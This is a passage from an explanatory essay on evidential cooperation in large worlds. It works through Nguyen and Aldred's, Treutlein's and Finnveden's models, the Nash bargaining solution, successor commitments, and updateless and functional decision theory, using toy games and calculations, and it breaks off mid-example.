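An evidential cooperator helps agents of a certain kind, and treats its own choice to help as evidence that others of that kind do the same. We can therefore make these calculations without identifying an alien who will help us. In trade on Earth, by contrast, we usually try to make sure that those we help return the favour.

The agents we help do not even have to be able to help us. Nguyen and Aldred illustrate this with three agents who know that they make decisions in very similar ways:

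- A can get $1 by doing nothing, or give B $4 by clapping her hands.
- B can get $1 by doing nothing, or give C $5 by whirring her antenna.
- C can get $2 by doing nothing, or give A $7 by stamping her wheel.

B can do nothing for A, so A has no trading partner. But A can describe her choice as keeping money or giving it, and expect the others to see theirs the same way. If A gives, C probably gives too, in which case A receives $7 at a cost of $1. By the condition for EDT, A should clap if doing so raises the probability that C stamps by more than one seventh. The threshold is one quarter for B and two fifths for C, so a moderate correlation could be enough for A but not for C.

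To help such agents, a civilisation in this position still needs some idea of what they want. Nguyen and Aldred think it could make fairly confident broad guesses, for example that agents who think about ECL would usually prefer more resources to fewer. This leaves open exactly whose values it should serve.

### When no act is plainly "the same act"

Clapping, whirring and stamping are different movements, but each agent in the example has only two options, and one is obviously the generous one. Real civilisations have an enormous range of options, and those open to one civilisation may have little in common with those open to another. Nguyen and Aldred imagine someone on Earth writing an article in favour of cooperation while an agent elsewhere adds more diverse moral views to the training of an AI system. Both acts might be helpful, but it is hard to say in what sense the agents are doing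 the same thing.

Our choice is evidence of what a distant civilisation does because the two choices are similar. Finnveden's *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations* defines our acausal influence over a civilisation as the probability that it takes its analogous action if we take ours, with its behaviour otherwise independent of ours. If it has no analogous action, our influence over it is zero.

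Oesterheld uses a cake-sharing game to show that the difficulty arises even among three agents who think alike. Each player cares only about how much they enjoy their own cake. The players can send each other pieces but cannot communicate.

| | Has | Prefers |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1** | 1 strawberry, 1 vanilla | vanilla, twice as much |
| **Player 2** | 3 vanilla | strawberry, four times as much |
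| **Player 3** | 1 strawberry | neither |

All three would be better off if player 1 had one strawberry and two vanilla cakes, player 2 had one strawberry cake, and player 3 had two vanilla cakes. Infinitely many other divisions would also make everyone better off. If player 1 sends player 2 a strawberry cake, is that evidence that player 2 will send vanilla in return, and if so, how much? EDT gives an answer once player 1 has probabilities for what the others do given each parcel player 1 could send. But even a player who knows that the others think in almost the same way has no obvious way to find those probabilities.

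Agents may also disagree about what counts as not cooperating, the baseline from which they measure generosity. In an example from Nguyen and Aldred's FAQ, another agent can give up $1 so that we receive $10, and it may also be able to give us $1 at no cost to itself. We might regard that free gift as the least it could do, while it regards giving us nothing as the neutral option.

People recognize analogies between different situations. Oesterheld gives the example of Anna, who hurts her right arm and bandages it with her left. When Bob later hurts his left arm, we expect him to bandage that arm rather than copy Anna and bandage his right, because we understand why she acted. Correlations between decisions likewise depend on the reasons behind them. This also prevents an agent from making a convenient exception for itself. A donation-game player called Dennis might like everyone to adopt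 the rule "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis". But if Dennis follows that rule because it serves his interests, the other players, reasoning the same way, will each make an exception for themselves.

### One abstract commitment

Nguyen and Aldred's answer is to move the decision up a level. Civilisations that could never match their particular acts might still face one choice in common, which is whether to commit to doing their best from then on for the combined values of all the agents who take part in ECL. If our making that commitment is evidence that others make it, the later acts can be as different as their circumstances require. The argument needs three assumptions:

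1. The commitment is natural enough to occur to many different agents.
2. Agents are able to commit themselves in this way.
3. All the agents are in reasonably similar situations when they decide whether to make it.

The commitment is arguably natural because it contains few arbitrary details. It mentions no species or particular good, and there are many more ways to write a biased version than an even-handed one. But two civilisations could adopt the same wording and still combine everyone's values differently, so some of the disagreement about particular acts may reappear as disagreement about what the combined values are.

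Agents' situations can also be more or less similar. In the three-agent example, C gave up twice as much as A for a smaller return. A civilisation with unusually large resources, or with values that nobody else can easily serve, would likewise have less to gain from joining, so it might decline even if it recognised the commitment.

A commenter on the FAQ questions whether we can make such a commitment, since intending to do something is different from making one's future self do it. Suppose we commit now, and our successors later find an opportunity to do far more for others' values than for their own. Their choice to take it would be evidence about what other agents do in that later situation. But they would already know whether the original commitment took effect, so their choice would no longer be evidence about what other civilisations chose at our present stage. The correlation that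 justified making the commitment might therefore give them no reason to keep it. The commenter is also wary of any irreversible change in values based on such a complicated philosophical argument.

This objection is stronger against a person's resolution than against a civilisation that can build successors with lasting goals. But the civilisation's commitment still has to be genuine. As Nguyen and Aldred point out, a civilisation that only superficially tries to make its AI systems cooperate has evidence that civilisations like it are equally superficial. More generally, an evidential agent that leaves itself a way out of its commitment should expect the agents whose commitments it hopes to benefit from to do the same.

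Nguyen and Aldred present the three assumptions as grounds for optimism but do not claim to have established them. Their best guess is that differences in options reduce the value of ECL without removing it. They also mention an unpublished argument that the problem is serious enough to make ECL irrelevant.

### Treutlein's model: beliefs in equilibrium

Work on ECL has continued on a small scale. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview*, which lists contributions up to 2025, ECL is not currently one of that organisation's research priorities. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, gave the first formal game-theoretic model of ECL. Researchers can use it to study what terms of cooperation evidential agents could settle on and how much they would gain.

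Each player in the model is a civilisation in its own region. Its type consists of its values and its circumstances, including what it can do for other types. A player knows its own type but can only assign probabilities to the types of others. Treutlein assumes that the value a player receives is a sum of separate contributions from each region, which rules out values such as concern for average happiness across the universe.

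The standard solution in game theory is a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing only its own strategy. Here that leads every civilisation to serve only its own values. Treutlein instead generalises Wolfgang Spohn's idea of a dependency equilibrium, which is based on a shared set of beliefs about how all the players will act, including any correlations between their acts. The beliefs form an equilibrium if every act a player might actually choose has at least as high an expected utility, conditional on choosing it, as any alternative.

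The definition must also cover acts that nobody will choose. If everyone is certain to cooperate, the probability of what others do given that one player defects is undefined, because calculating it requires dividing by zero. Treutlein therefore uses a sequence of beliefs that give every act a nonzero probability and converge to the equilibrium. He defines the conditional expected utilities as the limits along that sequence.

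A small game illustrates this. It has two types of player, and any other player is equally likely to be either type. Each player's act produces the following amounts for itself and for every other player.

| | For each player of its own type | For each player of the other type |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2 | 2 |
| **Defect** | 3 | 0 |

Treutlein considers beliefs on which players of the same type always act alike. With only one other player, cooperating is worth at most 2 + 2 = 4. Defecting is worth at least 3 + ½ × 3 = 4.5, because the other player has an even chance of being the same type, in which case they defect too. Defecting is therefore better whatever the correlation between the types, so no equilibrium with such beliefs includes cooperation.

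With ten other players, cooperating is worth 2 + 10 × 2 = 22 if everyone else cooperates, and defecting is worth 3 + 10 × 1.5 = 18 if everyone else defects. Suppose the players believe that they will all cooperate with probability 1 − 1/r and all defect with probability 1/r. Cooperating is the better act under these beliefs, and as r grows the beliefs approach certainty that everyone cooperates. Universal cooperation is therefore a dependency equilibrium. Cooperating is strictly better when there are at least three other players, because the extra unit a defector produces for itself is then less than the total it gains by cooperating, when it should expect an extra 0.5 units from each of the others.

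Our original figures for the two civilisations do not form an equilibrium of this kind. If both sides were known to reason evidentially from the same table and beliefs, neither would give any probability to refusing. So the 0.6 must include some doubt about whether the aliens reason this way. Treutlein shows that, with a large number of players, such doubt has the same effect as giving less weight to the types one doubts.

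### The Nash bargaining solution as a focal point

Dependency equilibria permit cooperation but barely restrict its terms. Treutlein extends a result of Spohn's to prove that any combination of definite strategies that leaves every player at least as well off as a Nash equilibrium is a dependency equilibrium. Every Nash equilibrium is also a dependency equilibrium, so the outcome where everyone refuses to cooperate qualifies too. The agents therefore need some other way to settle on a particular compromise.

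Treutlein treats this as a bargaining problem, which consists of the outcomes the players could reach together and a disagreement point, the outcome if they fail to agree. Agents in ECL don't exchange offers, but they still need a compromise, and they might converge on one that stands out. Game theorists call this a focal point or Schelling point, an option people choose without communicating because they expect others to notice it too.

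Treutlein's candidate is the Nash bargaining solution, the outcome that maximises the product of the players' gains over the disagreement point. In one example, Alice has 10 units of a resource and Bob has 5. Alice's utility equals the total number of units the two spend on her goals. Bob's goals have diminishing returns, applied separately to each person's spending: x units from one person give him √(2x), and his utility is the sum of the two amounts. If each serves only their own goals, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets about 3.16. Under the Nash solution, Alice and Bob each spend about 1.85 units on Bob's goals and the rest on Alice's. Alice's utility rises to about 11.3 and Bob's to about 3.85.

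The Nash solution has properties that agents with nothing in common might find reasonable. No other available outcome would make one player better off without making another worse off, and the solution does not depend on how the players are labelled. It also stays the same if we multiply one player's utilities by a positive constant, so the agents do not have to compare Alice's satisfaction with Bob's. The Nash solution is the only one that has these properties and meets one further condition, for instance that removing options nobody would have chosen makes no difference.

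Treutlein supports the claim that the Nash solution is easy to find by noting that Google Scholar searches for it return more than ten times as many papers as searches for its main rival, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Treutlein admits that the Nash solution had the advantages of being published first and carrying a famous name. Human publications are weak evidence about what aliens would discover, though maximising a product is at least a simple idea.

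### Gains from trade under uncertainty

When there are very many players, what a civilisation achieves in its own region is a negligible part of the total value it receives. Treutlein finds that a compromise then benefits a type if the gains it expects from other types outweigh the losses it expects from players of its own type, who also stop serving only their own values. The gains and losses are weighted by how common the type believes the players who cause them to be.

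Suppose there are many civilisations of two types, and they either all commit or all refuse. As in our original example, each commitment takes 1 unit from the values of the civilisation that makes it and gives the other type's values 3. If p is the probability that a given civilisation other than ours has the other type's values, committing is better for our values when 3p is greater than 1 − p, or when p is more than one quarter. If we were sure that everyone shared our values, committing would gain us nothing, because there would be nobody to trade with.

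Even when trade is possible, the gains can shrink quickly as p falls. In one of Treutlein's cases, two types have equal resources, and the value of spending on either type's goals grows with the square root of the amount spent. If each region has one unit of resources and both types assign the same probability p to meeting the other, the best even-handed compromise is for each to spend a share p²/(p² + (1 − p)²) of its resources on the other's goals.

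| p | Share spent on the other type | Gain over no trade |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 41% |
| 0.25 | 10% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 1% | 0.6% |

For small p, the gain is roughly proportional to p², because each side expects to meet fewer partners and each partner also gives less. Stuart Armstrong had earlier called this a "double decrease". If returns are logarithmic, the first resources spent on a neglected goal achieve more relative to later ones, and Treutlein finds that the gains are larger and decline more slowly as p falls. The gains from ECL therefore depend heavily on how quickly different values reach diminishing returns and on how common those values are.

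These results assume a finite number of agents who share the same prior probabilities, make one decision, and keep to it whatever they learn afterwards. Nguyen and Aldred make a similar assumption about commitment, so the model does not independently support it. The disagreement point is also uncertain, since agents who never negotiate have no obvious outcome to fall back on. Under the Nash solution, a group of players can sometimes do better by leaving the general compromise and forming a smaller one.

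A more basic difficulty is estimating the conditional probabilities. Nguyen and Aldred distinguish ECL from acausal trade, but Treutlein thinks there is no principled distinction. To work out what a similar but not identical agent does if we commit, we have to consider how it reasons about us, and it has to consider how we reason about it. We therefore cannot first establish figures such as 0.6 and 0.1 and then use them to choose, because we make part of the choice while working them out. Treutlein still thinks it sensible for people to make their best guesses. Max Daniel, commenting on an earlier draft, connected this problem with his own doubts that ECL has practical implications for humans.

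## What an evidential agent would commit its successors to, and for whose benefit

A civilisation that commits to helping distant aliens will leave most of the work to its successors. They will know things it did not, and they may reason in ways that correlate them with different aliens. Treutlein's model sets this problem aside, but Finnveden's *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?* addresses it by asking what successor an EDT agent would choose. That successor is usually called son-of-EDT, by analogy with son-of-CDT.

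Most of the analysis relies on a "no prediction" assumption. Agents may make correlated choices because they run similar algorithms, but no agent observes anything that depends on another's choice. More exactly, Alice's choice of act must not change the probability she assigns to anything Bob might observe, other than his own choice and its effects. This rules out simulation and spying, and leaves similarity as the only source of influence.

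### The cooperator that Alice does not build

Alice and Bob each deploy a successor, and the two successors play a prisoner's dilemma in which each can pay $1 to send the other $10. Each parent can deploy either a program that always refuses to pay or an updateless EDT agent, which evaluates paying and refusing using its parent's prior beliefs.

Alice follows EDT. She thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that Bob will deploy the updateless agent, and she is almost certain that his updateless agent and hers would act alike. But she also thinks her choice of successor is no evidence about which successor Bob deploys or what any successor will do.

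If Alice deployed the updateless agent, it would pay. It would value paying at 0.5 × $10 − $1, or $4. It would value refusing at about nothing, because a program that always refuses sends no money and an updateless counterpart would refuse too.

Alice, however, expects to do better with the refuser. She can expect Bob's updateless agent, if he deploys one, to go through the same calculation and pay, which gives her an expected $5 from Bob's side whichever successor she builds. She keeps all of it with the refuser, but only $4 with the updateless agent. Even if she is wrong about what Bob's agent would do, she is still $1 better off with the refuser, so she deploys it.

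The result depends on the assumption that the parents' choices are uncorrelated. Suppose instead that deploying the updateless agent made Alice more confident that Bob had deployed one. By the condition in the previous section, she should deploy it if her confidence rose by more than 0.1, since $10 × 0.1 equals the $1 it would pay out. Two people who face the same choice and reason in similar ways would often meet that condition. Finnveden removes the correlation between the parents to show that a correlation between their successors cannot substitute for it.

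### The parent's correlations and the successor's

Finnveden suspects that, in general, son-of-EDT benefits the agents its parent was correlated with when the parent chose a successor, and ignores any correlations it acquires later.

For a civilisation that builds an AI system unlike itself, the difference could be large. Imagine two distant civilisations, the first made up of people who think much as we do and the second run by machines that think like our AI. As in the earlier example, serving either loses us 1 unit, and either one's commitment would be worth 3 to us. Suppose our present choice has an influence of 0.5 on the first civilisation and none on the second, while our AI's later choices will have an influence of 0.5 on the second and none on the first. We would then value committing the AI to serve the first civilisation at 3 × 0.5 − 1, or 0.5, and committing it to serve the second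 at −1. An AI that applied EDT afresh would get the opposite answers, so we would want to build one that acted on our calculation instead of its own.

Son-of-EDT also differs from updateless EDT, at least on the reading Finnveden considers most natural. Both can use the parent's prior beliefs, but updateless EDT's decisions depend on what the successor's choice is evidence for, while son-of-EDT's depend on what the parent's choice was evidence for. If influence is equally strong in both directions, the possibilities are as follows.

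| | **Beliefs before new evidence** | **Beliefs after new evidence** |
|---|---|---|
| **Influence of the parent's choice** | The EDT parent, choosing a successor | Son-of-EDT |
| **Influence of the successor's choice** | Updateless EDT | A successor that follows updateful EDT |

This is partly a matter of terminology. *Smoking Lesion Steelman*, an online post on decision theory, calls a theory "updateless" if another theory would choose it as a policy at the moment of its birth. By that definition, the policy an EDT parent chooses for its successor is updateless. The two senses of "updateless" still imply different actions for Alice's successor, so anyone who proposes building an "updateless" evidential agent needs to specify whose choice the agent should treat as evidence.

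The example also shows that EDT does not always reproduce itself. Demski's *Understanding Trust* studies tiling, the persistence of an agent's properties over time. Tiling matters because an AI system's safeguards are of little use if the system has a motive to remove them. An EDT parent has a motive to replace EDT whenever its successor's correlations would differ from its own.

### Three agents in a circle

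Influence need not be mutual. Finnveden imagines Alice, Bob and Carol in a circle, where each can pay $1 to send $10 to the neighbour on their right. Before choosing, each learns whether that neighbour paid. (To start, one of them, picked at random, gets a report based on a coin toss.) Each has strong evidence about the neighbour on the right and none about the one on the left, and so has much more influence over the one on the left. This set-up breaks the no-prediction assumption, but it shows how sensible agents could have one-sided influence.

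In a second version, each agent has two buttons. Each button costs $1 to press and sends $3 to one of the other two agents. Alice has an influence of 0.5 over Bob, Bob has 0.5 over Carol, and Carol has 0.5 over Alice. Influence in the other direction is zero. Whom should Alice help?

If Alice sends money to Bob, she helps the agent she can influence. Bob's analogous act is to help Carol, the agent he can influence, which gives Alice nothing. If Alice instead sends money to Carol, she helps the agent who can influence her, and Bob's analogous act is to send $3 to Alice.

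| Alice sends $3 to | She pays | Expected gain through Bob | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob | $1 | $0 | −$1.00 |
| Carol | $1 | 0.5 × $3 | $0.50 |
| Both | $2 | 0.5 × $3 | −$0.50 |

So Alice helps Carol, over whom she has no influence. Bob and Carol reason the same way, and if all three pay, each ends up $2 ahead. Alice wants Bob to help those who can influence him, because she is one of them, and helping those who can influence her gives her evidence that he does. In *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, Nguyen and Aldred tentatively reach the same answer from their own example.

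Besides being influenced by someone, Alice must be able to influence someone, who must be able to influence someone else, and so on until the chain returns to her. An infinite line of agents might also work.

A circle of two is the simplest case, and Finnveden, in *Asymmetric ECL*, derives the condition for it. Let a be Alice's influence over Bob, as she sees it, and b his influence over her, as he sees it. Suppose each dollar Alice gives up is worth g dollars to Bob, each dollar Bob gives up is worth h dollars to Alice, and Bob can choose how much to give. If Alice gives up $1 and Bob gives up $k, Alice gains when a × h × k is more than 1, and Bob gains when b × g is more than k. Some value of k satisfies both when

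**a × b × g × h > 1**

If g and h are both 3, the product of the two influences must exceed one ninth for a deal to work. With influences of 0.5 for Alice and 0.25 for Bob, a deal is barely possible, provided Bob gives up between 67 and 75 cents for each dollar Alice gives up. Bob gives less because he thinks he has less influence over Alice than she thinks she has over him. If either influence is zero, no deal between the two can work, however large the benefits. Alice and Carol are in this position, so they need Bob.

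### How learning destroys influence

An updateful agent can influence only what it has not yet learned, so EDT can recommend turning down information that would cost nothing.

Suppose we, as one of the two civilisations, could find out whether the other commits without giving anything up. An updateful agent that looked would then refuse whatever it found, because refusing is always better by 1. If looking and then refusing is as bad a sign about the aliens as simply refusing, we should expect 0.3 units from looking, compared with 0.8 from committing without looking. An evidential civilisation would therefore give up as much as 0.5 units to avoid finding out.

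This conflicts with I. J. Good's theorem that free information never makes a decision worse in expectation. Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which the player may look inside the opaque box before choosing, and the predictor has taken into account how the player will respond to this offer. An EDT player who looks will take both boxes whatever is inside, so the opaque box is probably empty and the player leaves with $1,000. A player who declines to look and takes only the opaque box can expect about $1 million.

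Schwarz's repaired version of Good's argument shows that EDT will accept free evidence if two conditions hold. First, each possible finding must be as likely if the agent looks as it would be if the agent did not look and chose any given act. Second, given a finding and an act, each outcome must be equally likely whether or not the agent looked. Our example violates the first condition because the probability that the aliens commit is 0.6 if we commit without looking and 0.1 if we look. Dziurosz-Serafinowicz notes that CDT can also reject free evidence when the act of learning is a sign of something it does not cause.

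In both examples the information concerns something that depends on a prediction or another agent's choice, so neither example satisfies the no-prediction assumption. Finnveden finds that an updateful EDT agent can have reasons to avoid information even when the assumption holds.

One reason to commit before learning more is that new knowledge may change whom the agent's later self is correlated with. The later self might then spend resources on aliens the present agent has no influence over, or stop helping aliens it does influence. Another reason is that the agent may learn too much about its own bargaining position. Suppose either Alice or Bob will gain power, with equal chances, and whoever does could give up 1 unit to provide the other with 3. If each has an influence of 0.5 over the other, agreeing in advance is worth 0.5 × 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1, or 0.25, to Alice. Once she learns that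 she has the power, keeping the bargain would lose her 1 unit and Bob would have nothing to offer in return, so she won't make the bargain if she learns this before she can commit.

An agent that avoids news, or binds its successors before the news arrives, can foresee that its better-informed self will wish it had done otherwise. Arntzenius (2007) argues in *No Regrets* that a rational person should never be in this position, and that standard EDT permits it while standard CDT does not. An evidential agent can reply that its later self has learned nothing to show that the bargain was bad when it was made. The later self has lost its influence over the other party, so it sees only what it must give up. This reply will probably persuade only people who already accept that such influence is a reason to act.

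However, ignorance may not be necessary. In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow propose replacing "look before you leap" with the advice to make one's act depend on the answer to a question, which an agent can sometimes do without learning the answer. Their example is a computer programmed to bet according to a fact that only it can detect. The agent can also program it to bet the same way in every case, and so never has to respond to a fact that it would do better to ignore. A civilisation could likewise fix in advance how its AI should respond to discoveries. *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* describes updatelessness in much the same terms.

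### The evidence an EDT agent would pay for

An evidential agent that can commit to a full policy has good reason to seek some kinds of evidence about correlations. In the simplest case, which is symmetrical, Alice and Bob can each pay $1 to send the other $3. Each can also pay to press a button that reveals whether their influence on each other is 0.5 or 0.1. Sending the money is worthwhile only if the influence is above one third. If they think the two values are equally likely, paying the $1 regardless is worth 0.5 × $0.50 − 0.5 × $0.70, or −$0.10. Pressing the button and paying the $1 only if the influence is high is worth $0.25 minus the button's price, so they should press it at any price below $0.25.

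The answer is stranger in the circle of three. Suppose each influence of 0.5 is an independent, even chance of complete influence or none. For $0.10 each, Alice can find out whether she influences Bob, whether Bob influences Carol, or whether Carol influences Alice. Her only reason for helping Carol is her possible influence over Bob, so one might expect her to check that first.

But if Alice adopts the policy of paying only when she can influence Bob, Bob's analogous policy is to pay only when he can influence Carol. Alice then benefits only if she can influence Bob and Bob can influence Carol, which has a probability of one quarter. If she instead pays only when Carol can influence her, Bob's analogous policy is to pay only when Alice can influence him. That condition always holds when her choice affects his.

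| Alice's policy | Expected payment to Carol | Button | Expected gain through Bob | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always pay | $1.00 | none | $1.50 | $0.50 |
| Pay if Alice influences Bob | $0.50 | $0.10 | $0.75 | $0.15 |
| Pay if Carol influences Alice | $0.50 | $0.10 | $1.50 | $0.90 |

Alice should therefore spend resources on finding out who can influence her, but not on finding out whom she can influence, unless that bears on something else she needs to know. Finnveden compares this to a market in which a seller needs to know who values her goods most. How much she values other people's goods affects what they can charge her, but on average she gains nothing by investigating it. Finnveden nonetheless calls the conclusion "quite wild" and remains puzzled by it. The symmetrical case is reassuring because finding out who can influence you then also tells you whom you can influence.

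The buttons could stand for ordinary facts, such as whether Bob runs an algorithm like Alice's, or for the answer Alice would reach if she thought longer about what correlation is. The second kind of discovery probably matters more for cooperation with aliens, since we are unlikely to get data about them. It is also harder to model, because standard probability theory has no good account of an agent that is uncertain about logic or philosophy.

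#### What the successor should leave out

When son-of-EDT estimates who could influence its parent, the one thing it must ignore is what the parent chose. Given that Alice has already decided to help, the probability that she helps is 1 whatever Carol does, so Carol's estimated influence is zero. It is also zero if Alice has decided to refuse. A successor that updated on its parent's decision would therefore conclude that nobody had ever influenced the parent, and would help no one.

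Under the no-prediction assumption, Alice's successor cannot expect in advance that other evidence will lower its estimate of Carol's influence over Alice. Let x and y be two acts open to Carol, and let x′ be Alice's analogue of x. Using Carol's probabilities, her influence is P(x′ given x) − P(x′ given y). If the successor learns some fact e, the estimate becomes P(x′ given x and e) − P(x′ given y and e). Since e is equally likely whether Carol does x or y, the average of the new estimates, weighted by the probability of each possible finding, equals the old one. For example, an influence of 0.5 may turn out to be 1 or 0, so the successor will help Carol more in some cases and less in others.

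An updateful EDT agent that cannot modify itself has less use for such evidence. It would like its later self to help Carol more if Carol turns out to influence the agent's present choice. But the later self will act on that finding only if Carol also influences the later choice, so the agent has reason to seek only evidence that bears on both choices.

#### If the agents can predict each other

Several of these results would change without the no-prediction assumption. If Alice's and Bob's successors could see what the other parent had deployed, the updateless agent would do much better than the refuser. An agent would also value its influence for its own sake, as a player in Newcomb's problem cares how accurate the predictor is. The proof that learning leaves expected influence unchanged would fail, because the fact learned might depend on Carol's choice. And Finnveden extends the rule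 about whom to help to larger groups only if nobody predicts anybody. But the payoffs in the second version of the circle, before the agents can buy evidence, follow from the stated influences alone. The loss of influence from observing another agent's choice doesn't depend on the assumption either, since the assumption rules out such observations.

### Committing early

Nguyen and Aldred suggest that a civilisation may need to commit to ECL early because its acausal influence might shrink over time. In the two-civilisation example, an influence of 0.5 makes committing worth 0.5 more than refusing. Suppose a century of discoveries reduced our influence to 0.3. Committing would then be worth 0.1 less than refusing, so an updateful agent that had waited would refuse and miss the gain.

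Our descendants might also have more influence than we do, because they could come to reason in a way that many advanced civilisations share and so be correlated with far more aliens. An EDT agent today gets no benefit from those later correlations unless its present choice is also evidence about the same aliens. It would therefore see this prospect as another reason to bind its descendants, who would otherwise spend its resources on aliens whose choices aren't correlated with its own.

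Son-of-EDT can go on learning after the commitment, including about who could influence its parent, and adjust whom it helps. We know very little about what distant aliens want, or which of them resemble us, but that would be a strong reason to wait only if the commitment fixed the beneficiaries now. A civilisation does have to decide early what rule its successors will use to respond to what they learn. Finnveden does not know exactly what algorithm would do this, and a civilisation that bound itself to the wrong one might be unable to reverse the commitment.

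## Updateless decision theory: following the policy one would have committed to

A civilisation that follows evidential decision theory and wants to keep a bargain with distant aliens has to commit to it before learning too much, and it may not realise this in time. An updateless agent does not need that foresight, because it follows the policy that looked best from its earlier standpoint, whatever it has learned since.

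### Paying for something that did not happen

The standard illustration is counterfactual mugging, which *Towards a New Decision Theory* presents as a short computer program. A reliable predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if Omega predicts that the agent would have handed over the $100 on heads. The coin has landed heads, and Omega is asking for the money.

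Suppose the agent starts with $100 and Omega never makes mistakes. A policy of paying leaves the agent with nothing on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050. Refusing leaves it with $100 either way. A UDT agent therefore pays, even though it can see that the coin landed heads and that it will get nothing back. If Omega is fallible, paying is still the better policy as long as it raises the chance of receiving the $10,000 on tails by more than one percentage point.

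CDT and EDT agents refuse to pay once Omega asks, although both would have agreed if asked before the toss. LessWrong's *updateless decision theory* treats this as a safety problem for AI, because a system whose later choices conflict with its earlier plans has an incentive to modify itself, which is risky.

Updateless agents still use evidence. In another of Dai's examples, an urn holds five red and five white balls, and before each ball is drawn, the agent must state the probability that it will be red. The best policy is to state the proportion of red balls among those left, which is one half at first, four ninths after one red ball and three eighths after two. Bayesian updating would give the same answers, but the agent finds them by looking for the best rule for turning observations into predictions. UDT departs from ordinary updating only when what the agent would do after one observation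 affects how it fares after another, as in the mugging.

### Choosing the output of a function

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives similar advice. It treats a decision as the output of a mathematical function, which other people and machines may also compute or model. An agent following functional decision theory (FDT) asks which output of that function would have the best results.

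Yudkowsky and Soares call the relevant relation subjunctive dependence and illustrate it with calculators. If we found two working calculators on opposite sides of the universe, we would expect both to give 7336 for 6288 + 1048, though neither had ever influenced the other. They suggest that two species could independently arrive at the same decision theory in much the same way. If two calculators were both pink, however, that would be a coincidence, and buying a green one in Paris would not change the colour of one in Tokyo. When an FDT agent imagines choosing differently, it imagines changes in whatever depends on its decision function and leaves coincidental similarities unchanged.

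Their example closest to the mugging is Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. The predictor, who is right 99 per cent of the time, puts $1 million in the second box if it expects the agent to leave the $1,000 in the first box on seeing both full. When both are full, CDT and EDT agents take both, because they can see the money is there. An FDT agent compares the two outputs its function could give in this situation. If we assume that it would take both boxes when the second is empty, leaving the $1,000 has an expected value of $990,010 and taking it has an expected value of $11,000, so it takes only the second box.

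Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it is also rational to perform the act without having bound oneself. Binding takes foresight and sometimes money, while an FDT agent can do what the best commitment would have required without making it. In the hitchhiker problem, for example, it pays the driver on reaching the city even though no contract forces it to. An FDT agent also never expects to lose by learning something, because it can follow a policy of ignoring what it learns. An EDT agent facing the transparent boxes, by contrast, would pay for a blindfold to avoid seeing what is in them.

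This argument does not by itself give anyone a reason to help distant aliens. A CDT civilisation would never have committed to helping them, so following the policy it would have committed to still gives it no reason to help. Barnett's *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action* defends a theory of this kind, which evaluates policies but keeps CDT's causal notion of dependence. The theory gives special weight to predictors and simulations of the agent, so it presumably offers little reason to help aliens who merely resemble us.

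Even an updateless civilisation has to make sure its successors reason the same way. Demski's first results on tiling are about agents that use versions of UDT.

### Only one civilisation wins

The three theories' recommendations clearly differ if we change the example of the two civilisations. Suppose a draw with even odds leaves exactly one of them able to help the other. The winner can give up 1 unit of what it values to provide 3 units of what the other values. Alice and Bob could make this bargain only before they knew which of them would gain power. As before, we think the probability that the other civilisation would help if it won is 0.6 if our policy is to help and 0.1 if our policy is to refuse.

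Before the draw, the two policies have these values:

**We help if we win:** ½ × (−1) + ½ × 0.6 × 3 = 0.4

**We refuse if we win:** ½ × 0 + ½ × 0.1 × 3 = 0.15

If we win, we lose 1 by helping, and the other civilisation can do nothing for us, whatever its policy was. In the table, q is the fixed probability a CDT agent assigns to the other civilisation helping if that civilisation wins.

| | **Before the draw** | **After we win** |
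|---|---|---|
| **CDT** | Refuse: 1.5q, against 1.5q − 0.5 for helping | Refuse: 0, against −1 |
| **EDT** | Commit to helping: 0.4, against 0.15 | Refuse: 0, against −1 |
| **UDT** | Help: 0.4, against 0.15 | Help: still 0.4, against 0.15 |

An EDT civilisation will help only if it bound itself before the draw. A UDT civilisation will help whether or not it thought about the matter before then. In counterfactual mugging, a CDT agent would also have agreed beforehand to pay, since its agreement could affect Omega's prediction. Here a CDT civilisation refuses both before and after the draw, because nothing it does can affect the aliens.

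FDT's recommendations depend on which version the agent uses. The equations in the 2017 paper change the function's output only for the observations the agent has actually made. *FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* gives an example in which this leads to a bad outcome, a prisoner's dilemma between clones, one of whom learns that it is the guard and the other that it is the inmate. If both cooperate, the guard gets 4 and the inmate 3. If both defect, the guard gets 0 and the inmate −1. Each treats the function's output for the other role as fixed, so both defect. Before learning their roles, both would have preferred a policy of cooperating in either role. Two civilisations will never observe exactly the same things, so the same problem would arise between them. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version that chooses whole policies, which avoids this problem.

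#### When there are many draws

EDT may recover some of the gain if many civilisations are in the same position. Suppose there are 1,001 pairs like ours, each with one civilisation that has our values and one that has the other side's. Suppose also that our helping raises by 1 percentage point the probability that each of the other winners helps.

If each pair has its own draw and we win ours, about 500 of the other winners have the other side's values and 500 have ours. If we help, we can expect five more winners in each group to help. Help from the first five is worth 15 to us, while help from the other five loses us 5. Our own act loses us another 1, so we gain 9 in total, and an EDT civilisation helps even after learning that it has won. Before the draws, the policy was worth about 9.5 more than refusing, so learning the result has made little difference.

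If a single draw decides all the pairs, EDT may refuse to help. For example, the laws of physics might let only civilisations with our values grow powerful. All 1,000 other winners would then share our values, and if we helped, we could expect ten more of them to give up a unit each. Including our own unit, that is a loss of 11, so EDT refuses. UDT still helps, because before the draw the policy was worth the same 9.5. The two theories therefore disagree most when the outcome depends on facts that are the same everywhere. When outcomes vary from place to place, a large universe contains real agents in the situations we have learned we are not in, and EDT can take account of them.

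### Counting the same evidence twice

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argues separately that evidential agents in a large universe should not update at all. Suppose an agent gives a mathematical statement X a probability of 50 per cent. A calculator that is right 99 per cent of the time then reports that X is true. Someone offers the agent a bet that wins $1 if X is true and loses $1,000 if it is false. The bet looks bad, with an expected value of 0.99 × $1 − 0.01 × $1,000, or −$9.01.

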